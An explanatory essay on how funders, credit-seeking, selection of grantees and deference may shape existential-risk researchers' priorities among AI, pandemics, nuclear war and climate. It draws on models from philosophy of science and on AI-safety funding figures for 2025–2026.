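# How Social Status and Funding Shape Which Existential Risks Researchers Prioritise

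## The risks, the researchers and the funders

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end the human species or permanently ruin its future. Researchers work in a few university centres, in charities and think tanks, and inside AI companies. They disagree about which danger deserves most attention, as do people outside the field. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the United Nations' digital library and found that nuclear war accounted for over two-thirds of the mentions of existential risks. When 1,128 adult US citizens each picked up to three likely causes of human extinction for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 16% AI, which ranked fifth. In the specialist literature, AI comes first. *The state of global catastrophic risk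 research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) sorted the field's publications by the references they share. AI had the most papers of any single danger, climate change came a close second, and nuclear war did not form a group of its own.

Some of this disagreement comes from how surveys frame the question. The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (2024) surveyed people in government, business, civil society and academia across 136 countries about which risks matter most and which ones international institutions are least ready for. Eleven risks scored high on both counts, including AI, a new pandemic and biological risks, but not nuclear war. The same respondents placed large-scale wars among the ten most important risks, according to a chart on the data-graphics site Voronoi, so war was presumably left off because of their answers about readiness. Rankings also depend on the time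 horizon. In the World Economic Forum's survey, as reported in The National's *Threat of state-based arms conflict dominates World Economic Forum's 2025 Global Risks* (2025), harm from AI ranked low overall but was among the risks that climbed most when respondents looked ten years ahead instead of two. Institutions also view risk through their own work. The World Academy of Art and Science compared how different bodies rank global risks and found the same threats recurring, with insurers stressing new liabilities and intelligence agencies stressing security.

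If specialists rank existential risks differently from the public, that alone is not a sign that anything has gone wrong. It is harder to tell how much of the specialists' ranking comes from funding and status, and how much from judgements they reached on other grounds.

### What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk that a large share of humanity will die or be severely harmed, whether or not humanity could recover. A war that killed two billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

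Governments tend to use the looser standard. The US Congress, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, and asked for an assessment of six such risks: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Policy Horizons Canada (2023), a government foresight body, acknowledges that there is "no standard list".

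The definition of existential risk that researchers adopt partly determines how they rank the risks, even before they estimate any probabilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who first formally defined the concept, based it on the loss of humanity's potential, which he later spelled out as a failure to reach and keep "technological maturity". In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that this definition counts both near-term extinction by nuclear war and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technical progress as existential catastrophes. They suspect that most people would not see the two as comparable.

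Four dangers dominate the debate over priorities. With AI, the fear is that people will build a system far more capable than themselves and mistakenly give it goals whose pursuit destroys them. Engineered pandemics are a concern because the gene-editing methods that could cure disease could also help someone make a pathogen worse than any in nature. Nuclear war could kill people far beyond the blast zones through "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight and causes harvests to fail around the world. Climate change would threaten humanity less directly, through food shortages and the collapse of societies. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) treats it as an amplifier of other hazards. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity close to many people in the field, argues in *The public is more concerned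 about AI causing extinction than we thought* that climate change is among the world's top problems and is unlikely to cause extinction, but may make other extinction threats worse.

### How the field grew

Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 out of concern about what they had made, and the *Bulletin* introduced its Doomsday Clock two years later. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. SJ Beard and Emile Torres tell this history in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), and personal standing plays a part in it early on. The astronomer Carl Sagan, by then a television celebrity, presented the nuclear-winter hypothesis in a mass-market magazine in October 1983, before the scientific paper he had co-written came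 out. In a 2003 book, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the odds of civilisation surviving the century at about one in two. Beard and Torres think this estimate has little scientific value, but they record that it drew scholars and the public to the subject. This is one case, and attention is not the same as belief, but it is close to a pure example of people listening because of who was speaking.

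Until the turn of the century, most researchers studied one danger at a time. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002), who was then at Yale, grouped these dangers into a single class that included machine intelligence and nanotechnology as well as the familiar threat of nuclear holocaust. He came to the subject through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. This gave him a particular reason to care about advanced technologies, because the future he hoped for depended on them and they were also what was most likely to prevent it. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012, with the technology investor Jaan Tallinn among its founders.

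The next wave of people came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its members began with global poverty. Some then reasoned that most of the people who will ever live have yet to be born, so preventing extinction might do more good than anything else. In a history that runs to 2020, Beard and Torres guess that effective altruists made up a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority". They think the movement's biggest contribution was perhaps the money it brought. Researchers from disaster studies, earth science and public policy have joined since. Many are indifferent or hostile to transhumanism, consequentialist ethics or both. Consequentialism, a common view among effective altruists, holds that an act is right or wrong only by its results. Jehn and colleagues count around 10 publications in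 the field in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023.

AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing such harm, grew up largely outside this academic setting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit independent of any university. AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind later hired their own safety teams.

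Four kinds of funder pay for this work. Governments fund a lot of relevant science, usually under headings such as public health, defence or climate. Older foundations, such as the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the MacArthur Foundation, have long funded work on nuclear policy. Technology donors are newer. The largest is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), which mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Cremer and Kemp also name Tallinn, Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin as donors. AI companies pay researchers to study the dangers of the companies' own products.

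### What people say and what they work on

A researcher's stated ranking is the order she gives the risks when asked. Her revealed ranking is the order implied by what she works on, and a donor's is the order implied by what the donor funds. Treating the revealed ranking as the honest one is often a mistake, because people may put little effort into a danger they believe in, even when nobody's grant is at stake. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

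Researchers' revealed rankings can also change very fast. In 2020 the number of papers on pandemics rose, while the number in every other group in the field fell or stayed flat. Jehn and colleagues suggest that people had turned from other risks to COVID-19. Researchers could have done so without changing their minds about the long-run danger of AI or nuclear war, because a pandemic was under way and they could help.

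Stated rankings may not be sincere. Beard and Torres raise the possibility that scholars have held back criticism of the field and of effective altruism for fear that resources would go elsewhere, though they do not count such cases. If this happens, surveys would overstate agreement among researchers.

There are perfectly good reasons to rank one risk first and work on another. Effective altruists usually judge a cause area (a problem that donors and researchers treat as one unit when they divide up money and careers) by its importance, its tractability and its neglectedness, meaning how little effort it already receives. The logic is that of diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of the effort on a problem buys the same amount of progress. Then the value of one more person is roughly

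importance × tractability × personal fit ÷ people already at work,

where personal fit is how productive this particular person would be on this particular problem. Take a researcher who thinks nuclear war twice as important as engineered pandemics and equally tractable, and who sees ten times as many people working on it (the numbers are invented). If she would be equally good at either, she does five times as much good by working on pandemics. If she is a weapons physicist who would get ten times as much done on nuclear questions, the answer flips, and nuclear work is twice as good. Her stated ranking is the same in both cases.

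According to Beard and Torres, effective altruists turned to AI safety partly because they thought it was tractable and more neglected than nuclear security or climate change. They did not necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Anyone who infers their beliefs from their job titles will therefore overstate how dangerous they think AI is compared with other risks.

Neglectedness depends partly on money, though, because the number of people already working on a risk depends on what donors have paid for. A donor who fills a field makes it less neglected, which should send the next newcomer elsewhere. If newcomers keep arriving, something other than neglectedness is attracting them, perhaps a higher estimate of the danger or the availability of jobs. According to Beard and Torres, Open Philanthropy first developed the framework, so a researcher who uses it to justify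 her choice of topic is relying on a funder's method.

### Five ways to end up agreeing with a funder

Cremer and Kemp observe that the outlook of the field's founding texts "appears to resonate with key funders". Their example is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, whose essays on the "most important century" strongly echo that outlook. If a donor and the researchers it supports all put AI first, their agreement could have come about in five quite different ways.

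The donor may have looked for people who already put AI first and funded them. This is a selection effect, which changes the field because those people now have posts and students, but doesn't change any individual. Or the researchers may have moved to AI because grants or recognition were available there, whatever they privately thought. This is an incentive effect, which changes what people work on before it changes what they believe. In a belief effect, money or standing changes what a person sincerely thinks about the risks, perhaps because someone who spends every day among AI-safety colleagues constantly hears the case for prioritising AI and seldom hears the case for prioritising nuclear war.

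Deference does not depend on money. A researcher adopts the ranking because people she respects hold it. This can be sensible if she has no time to check the arguments herself, but it also means that of a hundred people who agree, perhaps only three have thought it through. The last possibility is a common cause, where the donor and the researchers read the same arguments and were persuaded by them. In one version, the researchers got there first and convinced the donor, so influence ran in the opposite direction to the money.

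Each of these five explanations would produce agreement almost every time, so agreement alone cannot tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely under all five does not change their relative odds. The explanations differ in what they predict when something changes.

| Explanation | What to expect if the donor moves its money from AI to nuclear war |
| --- | --- |
| Selection effect | AI researchers keep their views and lose posts; different people get funded |
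| Incentive effect | The same people switch to nuclear topics; their private views stay put |
| Belief effect | The same people come, probably slowly, to think nuclear war the greater danger |
| Deference | Little change, unless the people they respect change their minds |
| Common cause | Little change in belief, unless a new argument moved the donor and reaches the researchers too |

Bostrom was writing about machine intelligence in 2002, years before effective altruism had money to give, so its money cannot have created the founders' concern. The money may still explain why so many others came to share it. The five explanations also reinforce one another. A donor selects people who agree with it, the posts it funds give them prestige, and students defer to them. Some of those people then write the books that persuade the next donor, who will truthfully say that the arguments were persuasive.

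## Models of how credit and grants steer a field

Philosophers of science and economists have modelled how three of these explanations could work: researchers compete for credit, funders choose whom to keep, and latecomers copy the people who went first. They had chemists, heart specialists and followers of fashion in mind, so their models are not evidence about existential-risk researchers. The models are useful for seeing how small an influence can shift a field, and for working out what else we should observe if a particular influence caused the shift.

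### Competing for credit

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build physical models, and they all agree that crystallography is more likely to work. If each chemist chooses the method with the best chance of success, they all choose crystallography. In Kitcher's example, only model-building could have found the structure, so they never find it. The community needed some chemists to work on a method that everyone, including them, thought was less likely to succeed.

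The chemists in the country next door are egoists, and they do better. Whoever discovers the structure will win a prize, and Kitcher assumes that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. He compares this to a lottery, in which your chance of collecting is the chance that the lottery pays out at all, divided by the number of tickets. With N chemists, n of them on crystallography, a crystallographer gains by switching when

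p₂(N − n + 1) / (N − n + 1) > p₁(n) / n,

where p₁(n) is the chance that crystallography succeeds with n people on it, and p₂ is the same function for model-building. As crystallography fills up, each person's share of its chances shrinks, and some people leave.

In the simpler of Kitcher's two versions, each extra person helps less than the one before: p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. In an example with 100 chemists and k = 0.1, p is 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building. The numbers are invented, and Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method can work. If all 100 chemists use crystallography, they have a 60% chance of finding the structure. Prize-seekers settle at 68 on crystallography and 32 on model-building, which raises the chance to 89%. A planner with full control would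 choose about 53 and 47, which would add less than one percentage point.

All 100 chemists still think crystallography is the better method, but 32 of them work on something else because it is less crowded. This is another reason not to infer people's beliefs from their job titles.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, applied the same kind of reasoning to the "priority rule", which gives all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it, however close rivals came. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he explains the rule as a way of distributing resources across research programmes to benefit society most. *Economic Approaches to Understanding Scientific Norms* (2012) compares this explanation with one by Max Albert and finds that the two differ profoundly in substance, although both come from the same family of formal methods. In *Herding and the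 quest for credit* (2013), Strevens writes that, if all goes well, the rule keeps further resources from going to fashionable but oversubscribed ideas, and he then investigates how it might fail to do so.

It can fail when credit is out of proportion to the value of the work. Suppose 100 researchers divide themselves between two equally important risks, AI and engineered pandemics, and n people working on either risk complete n/(n + 10) of the solution. Ten people get halfway and 40 get four-fifths of the way, so returns diminish quickly. The people working on a risk share the credit for its progress equally, so each receives w/(n + 10), where w is the credit per unit of progress. If w is the same for both risks, the researchers split 50/50 and progress is about 0.83 on each risk, or about 1.67 in total.

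Let work on AI earn three times the credit for the same progress. People now move until credit per head is equal again:

3/(n₁ + 10) = 1/(n₂ + 10), with n₁ + n₂ = 100.

The solution is 80 people on AI and 20 on pandemics, although nobody has changed her mind about either danger. Progress on AI rises from 0.83 to 0.89, progress on pandemics falls from 0.83 to 0.67, and the total drops by 7% to 1.56. Adding the two figures understates the loss if humanity has to get through both dangers. If each figure is the chance of averting that risk, and the two are independent, the chance of averting both falls from 69% to 59%.

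If AI really is three times as important, so that the extra credit is deserved, the best split is about 66/34, but credit-seekers still overshoot to 80/20. A researcher who joins the AI group takes an equal share of its credit, and part of that share would otherwise have gone to her colleagues, so her reward is larger than what she adds. In this example the overshoot cancels the whole benefit of moving away from an even split, and 80/20 is worth exactly as much as 50/50. Both are far better than sending all 100 to AI, so Kitcher's egoists still do better than his idealists. But a field whose credit tracks importance perfectly can still put too many people on its top risk.

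In Kitcher's other version of the model, work on a method achieves little at first, speeds up once enough people have joined, and then levels off. Suppose the ceilings are still 60% and 30%, and a method needs 30 people to reach its ceiling. If all 100 chemists are on crystallography, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. One who leaves to build models alone has a 0.1% chance, so nobody leaves, and the egoists all stay on one method, as the idealists did. Moving becomes worthwhile only when eight people leave together. Kitcher therefore sees some merit in laboratory heads who can take their students with them. A donor who pays for a whole new centre can likewise move a group to a neglected risk, which in this version of the model corrects a bias that credit alone would leave in place.

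All of these calculations assume that a topic becomes less rewarding as more researchers join it. That holds for a prize with one winner, but less well when credit comes as citations, invitations and jobs, because each newcomer may also cite, invite or hire those already there. If this effect is strong enough, credit per researcher rises as the topic gets more crowded, which encourages researchers to cluster instead of spreading out.

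### Who decides what earns credit

Kitcher takes the prize as given, whereas the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who developed his account of science from the 1970s on, thought that scientists also compete to define it. He described a science as a "field" in which people of unequal standing struggle for authority, meaning both recognised competence and the power to say what counts as competence. Standing works like capital, and people choose topics partly for the recognition they expect in return. Only other specialists can judge the work, so scientists depend on their competitors for recognition. Those at the top benefit from defending the definition of good work that put them there. Newcomers can earn standing under the existing rules or, at greater risk, try to change them.

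The threefold credit for AI in the worked example was an unexplained assumption. Bourdieu explains why such a premium might last. The people who hold posts and edit volumes because of their work on AI also judge which contributions are important. On this view, the argument over whether to define existential risk by lost "technological maturity" is partly about whose expertise matters, since a climate scientist has much less to offer under that definition than a theorist of machine intelligence.

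This account is hard to falsify because it fits almost any career. A researcher who moves to AI can be described as gaining status, and one who stays with nuclear war as betting that the rules for earning credit will change. The account is most useful as a reminder that credit is not a fixed quantity handed out by a neutral judge. Explaining a particular case also requires independent evidence, such as who sat on which panel and what they rejected.

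### Choosing who stays

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses the history of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to show how a sponsor can mislead a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. Doctors widely prescribed these drugs for years, on the theory that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply raised patients' odds of dying. They had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

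Heart specialists disagreed about these drugs before much money arrived. Bernard Lown at Harvard, who had proposed the theory, warned that the drugs could make matters worse, and his group judged a drug by whether patients lived, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged it by whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks and cost far less, so drug companies gave contracts to them. When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his view, and the money let him publish a great deal. He chaired the industry's conference on how regulators should evaluate such drugs, and researchers like him wrote the textbooks and sat on the official advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, even people without industry money were judging drugs by whether the irregular beats stopped.

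To rule out even a slight, unconscious bias from funding, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which grants have no direct effect on what recipients think. Twenty researchers choose between giving a drug, which works 45% of the time, and withholding it, which works 50% of the time. In each round they test whichever option they think is better, then update by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of their contacts. Their methods differ, so some overestimate the drug and others underestimate it. A sponsor pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns the methods of someone already there, with productive researchers the most likely to be copied.

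In the model, a typical researcher runs 75 trials a round. A grant that pays for 100 more makes her 2.3 times as likely as an unfunded colleague to train the next newcomer, and it also makes her results a much larger share of the shared evidence. Even small grants made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger grants made it less likely still. When all the researchers used the same method, the sponsor had nobody to favour and its grants did no harm.

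A much simpler example of the same process, with invented numbers, uses grant renewal in place of productivity. A quarter of the researchers in a field favour AI. Funders renew 90% of those researchers' grants and 60% of everyone else's, and the vacancies go to newcomers whose views are split in the same proportions as those of the researchers who remain. Of every 100 researchers, 22.5 of the 25 who favour AI remain after one round, along with 45 of the other 75, so AI's share rises to 22.5 out of 67.5, or a third. Each round multiplies the odds that a researcher favours AI by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the share rises from 25% to 33%, 43%, 53%, 63% and, after five rounds, 72%. A survey at that point would find that a large majority sincerely put AI first, even though no researcher had changed their mind.

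Much of this comes from how newcomers join the field. If they came from outside with the original mix of views, a quarter of them favouring AI, the share favouring AI would be 45% after five rounds and would never rise above 57%. So the effect of a funder's preferences depends heavily on whether the people it funds also train and hire the next generation. A few centres and fellowships bring in many of the newcomers to existential-risk research, so the version in which surviving researchers recruit people like themselves may be closer to the truth, though that would need checking against hiring records.

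Holman and Bruner tested two ways for a public agency to counter industry influence with independent funding. When the agency funded the most productive researchers, the community became less accurate, because industry-sponsored researchers looked more productive and so received public money as well. Accuracy improved significantly when the agency instead ignored industry-funded work in judging applicants. A university that hires on publication counts resembles the agency in the first case. It may magnify the preferences of whichever donor paid for the publications, even if it has no view about AI or nuclear war.

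A drug company profits from one answer, whereas a philanthropist who funds AI safety usually thinks AI is the greatest danger and would want to know if it were not. But selection does not require a bad motive. A sincere but slightly mistaken donor who backs the people whose reasoning seems soundest will bias the field just as a drug company would.

In Holman and Bruner's simulation, selection also affects what researchers believe. No individual changes in the renewal example, and the sponsored researchers in the simulation keep their methods. But the unsponsored researchers change their beliefs, because they update honestly on results that the sponsor has skewed. Someone who reads ten careful papers on AI risk for every one on nuclear winter is in a similar position, whoever pays her salary.

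### Following those who went first

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model of deference. In the model, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. An informational cascade begins when it becomes rational to follow the others whatever one's own evidence suggests.

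Suppose researchers must say in turn whether AI or nuclear war is the greater danger. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and follows her own evidence if the odds are tied. The first two say AI. The third has evidence for nuclear war. Each earlier choice multiplies the odds in favour of AI by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and her own evidence divides them by 2.33, so the odds still favour AI by 2.33 to 1 and she says AI. The fourth knows that the third would have said AI whatever her evidence, so she learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the third. The same holds for everyone after her, so they all say AI regardless of their own evidence.

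The first two people are both wrong in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3), and everyone after them is then wrong too. If the first two disagree, the third and fourth are in the same position as they were, which raises the field's overall chance of ending up in a wrong cascade to about 16%. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that a person facing a tie flips a coin, which makes each choice less informative and raises the figure to about 25%. If 21 people with equally reliable evidence had instead voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would have been wrong less than 3% of the time, because each vote would have revealed the voter's own evidence, which choices made in a cascade do not.

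Prestige makes this worse. Suppose the first person to speak is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%. The second person should defer to the first even when her own evidence disagrees, so the whole field copies one person and is wrong 29% of the time. Everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first were slightly less reliable than the rest, because the second would then follow her own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues briefly apply this to science. They expect the adoption of a theory to depend on the reputation of those who first championed it, because few physicists can check the evidence for every major theory.

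Their evidence for cascades in real life is suggestive at best. Tonsillectomy became routine for millions of children without any controlled study to support it. In England in 1938, the rate was half the national average in some regions and three times the average in others, and the only factor anyone could point to was local medical opinion. Doctors copying their neighbours could explain this pattern, but so could doctors having had different teachers or being paid in different ways.

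Cascades break easily, unlike agreement that rests on rewards or punishments. A consensus held together by credit gets sturdier with each new member, but a cascade of a thousand people is no sturdier than a cascade of three, because only the first couple of choices carried any information. Public evidence weaker than one person's private evidence can be enough to end a cascade, and so can a suspicion that the facts may have changed. In one of the paper's examples, where private evidence is right 90% of the time, the correct choice changes with a probability of 5%, but the crowd's behaviour changes with a probability of over 9%. A field could therefore switch from one risk to another even though neither danger had changed.

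Unlike the people in this model, researchers publish their reasons. If everyone could see everyone else's evidence, a long enough run of contrary evidence would overturn an early mistake. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), likewise allows that observing others can pool information efficiently as well as block learning completely. How close existential-risk research comes to a cascade therefore depends on how many people work through the published arguments and how many only note who accepts them. The model also assumes that each person's evidence is independent. If the first two people formed their views from the same book, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one opinion, and they are both wrong in 30% of cases, not 9%.

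### Where the models do not fit existential risk

Kitcher assumes that anyone can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one once it has been produced. That is reasonable for the structure of a molecule, but success in reducing existential risk is harder to recognise. If humanity survives, the work may have succeeded or the danger may have been small all along, and after a catastrophe nobody would be left to assign credit. Suppose a researcher thinks a risk has a 10% chance of destroying humanity this century, and that a safety programme is equally likely to have halved that chance or done nothing. If humanity survives the century, her confidence that the programme worked should rise from 50% to 51%.

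Smaller successes are visible, such as a vaccine that protects people, a monitoring system that catches a planted test case or a treaty between two governments. These allow credit to go to good work within a cause area, but they help far less in comparing cause areas, because nobody knows how much a vaccine or a treaty reduces the chance of extinction. Where success can't be seen, credit has to depend on something else, such as publications, the opinion of senior colleagues or the interest of a donor. Kitcher also shows that scientists who want posterity to remember them as early champions of the winning theory will divide themselves sensibly between rival theories. That motive depends on there being later generations who have found out which theory was right.

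The same problem removes the corrections that the other two models rely on. The heart-drug disaster ended because of a trial that counted deaths, which many industry-funded researchers helped to lead, but no trial can count extinctions. Cascades usually right themselves if public evidence keeps arriving. If private evidence is right 75% of the time, the chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade is 81% with no public evidence, 86% with an average of one public signal along the way, and 98% with an average of ten. Researchers do get some public signals about existential risk, from near misses, laboratory accidents and the behaviour of new AI systems. However, the calculation assumes that people agree about what public signals show, and they disagree about what these events show.

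Kitcher concedes that the scientists in his model know more than real ones could, since they can put a number on each method's chance of success for any number of workers. He defends this as an exaggeration of the ordinary sense that a method has too many or too few people working on it. For existential risk, how the chance of success changes as researchers are added is itself disputed. The hundredth AI safety researcher should probably go elsewhere if returns diminish from the start, but should stay if the field needs a critical mass that it has not yet reached.

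His chemists can also switch methods without retraining, and their number is fixed. In reality a nuclear physicist would need years to become useful in virology, so money and credit probably steer students more than professors. Donors can also enlarge a field. If a donor adds 60 AI researchers to the group that split 50/50 between AI and pandemics, AI's share rises from half to more than two-thirds, but pandemic research loses nobody and total progress rises from 1.67 to 1.75. A growing share for AI therefore doesn't prove that other risks have lost researchers. That depends on whether the new people would otherwise have worked on those risks.

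### What each explanation predicts

A belief effect and a common cause also belong in the comparison, though none of the three models covers them. Records of the same people over several years can distinguish between most of the five explanations, particularly if the funding stops during that time.

| Explanation | Who changes topic | Whose probabilities move | What happens when the money stops |
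| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive effect (Kitcher, Strevens) | Researchers already in the field, and students most of all | Nobody's | People drift to whatever earns credit next, as far as retraining allows |
| Selection effect (Holman and Bruner) | Nobody; people who favour other risks leave and newcomers replace them | Not those of the people funded; other researchers' may move if the evidence they read becomes lopsided | The new mix of views persists for as long as the survivors train the newcomers |
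| Belief effect | People who take the money or join the prestigious group, after they change their minds | Theirs, and not those of similar people who stayed outside | Beliefs last longer than the grants and may fade slowly |
| Deference (Bikhchandani and colleagues) | People who arrive after the leaders have declared themselves | The followers', towards the leaders' | Nothing, until a leader defects or public evidence arrives; then many switch at once |
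| Common cause | Anyone the argument persuades, with or without a grant | Those of funded and unfunded readers alike | Views stay put, and people look for other ways to pay for the same work |

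## Who pays for work on each risk, and how grants are decided

In Holman and Bruner's simulation, even small grants could steer a field. How far one donor could steer existential-risk research depends on what share of the funding that donor provides and how many people decide where the money goes.

### Money for AI safety

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who give or seek grants, lists eleven funders, with the amount each gave to AI safety in 2025 and a forecast for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses based on public information.

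| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
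| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Five smaller funders | Various | $19 million | At least $30 million |

The 2025 column totals $554 million, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for 72%. Funding is as concentrated as it would be with 1.8 funders of equal size, by the usual measure of concentration (the sum of the squared shares).

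The 72% is approximate, but it is hard to get the figure much below two-thirds. According to a breakdown on Manifund, an open platform for small grants, Coefficient's public database lists $324.3 million in 2025 from its AI fund and $85.0 million from its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund, which is not only for AI. Without the second fund, Coefficient's share drops to 68%. Coefficient also does not publish all its grants. If it made another $100 million of unlisted AI grants that year, its share would be about 76%.

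The forecasts for 2026 imply that Coefficient's share will fall to 56%. It may fall further, because Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks. But the forecasts are shaky, since the bulletin's figure for Longview is simply double what Longview moved in the first half of the year.

Governments and companies add smaller grants. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has raised £27 million and announced its first 60 awards. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, so some of the money comes from companies and philanthropists rather than the state. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total from a fund linked to the AI industry. Coefficient dominates AI-safety philanthropy, but its share of all AI-safety spending must be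 lower, because companies also fund their own safety teams and governments pay to run their institutes.

### Money for the other dangers

Coefficient also has a biosecurity fund. It has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million since it began, according to a March 2026 copy of the fund's page in the Longterm Wiki. The AI fund gave more than that in 2025 alone.

Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk programmes include no dedicated fund for nuclear war or climate change. Grants for those risks would come from *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, which covers work outside the other two funds. It has given over $400 million in total, but it also concentrates on advanced AI and bioengineering. Coefficient's funding therefore puts AI first, engineered pandemics second, and nuclear war and climate change far behind.

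Judging by their spending, philanthropists as a whole rank the risks differently. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimates that foundations and individuals gave very roughly $9 billion to $16 billion to work on climate change in 2023, at least 16 times the 2025 total for AI safety. Private funding for nuclear policy is in the tens of millions of dollars a year, and it fell when the MacArthur Foundation left the field. But most climate donors fund emissions cuts, and few fund research on whether warming could end civilisation, so a strict definition of existential-risk research would exclude most of the climate money.

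Some grants cover more than one risk. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) has promised $100 million through 2031, an average of about $20 million a year, for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing together. Anyone adding up funding by risk has to decide how to divide such grants.

Government spending makes the comparison harder still, because governments pay for most research on disease and climate. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases alone has had a budget of around $6 billion a year. Most of it goes to ordinary infections, and there is no agreed way to estimate how much also protects humanity from an engineered pandemic. If the share is 1%, that is $60 million a year, about a ninth of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025, but if it is 10%, the agency outspends every funder in the table. Climate spending is also hard to divide, since a weather satellite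 serves farmers and airlines as well as researchers studying extreme warming.

So philanthropic totals are a poor measure of how much effort humanity puts into each danger, but they may be a better guide to who can influence researchers' rankings. A virologist with a government grant has to produce useful work on viruses, but doesn't have to judge whether they are more dangerous than AI. Private donors pay for many of the centres and fellowships where people do make that comparison. A few million dollars for those programmes could change the field's stated ranking more than a billion spent on vaccines.

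### Fewer, larger grants

About ten years ago Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and in 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit, according to Forbes India. By 2025 Coefficient was giving over $1 billion a year across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that this was over 50% more than in 2024. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with Berger for the news site Semafor, reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

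Grants have also grown. Coefficient Giving says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million this calendar year. Manifund's breakdown lists 189 grants from the AI fund in 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 so far in 2026, averaging $3.2 million. The 2026 average may fall if smaller grants take longer to reach the database, but the database also omits Coefficient's largest-ever AI-safety grant.

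That grant, announced in July 2026, is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution's own statement, describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient is the only initial funder, although Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later. If Coefficient pays the full amount, Resolution will receive more than the $154 million that the other ten funders in the bulletin gave to all of AI safety in 2025.

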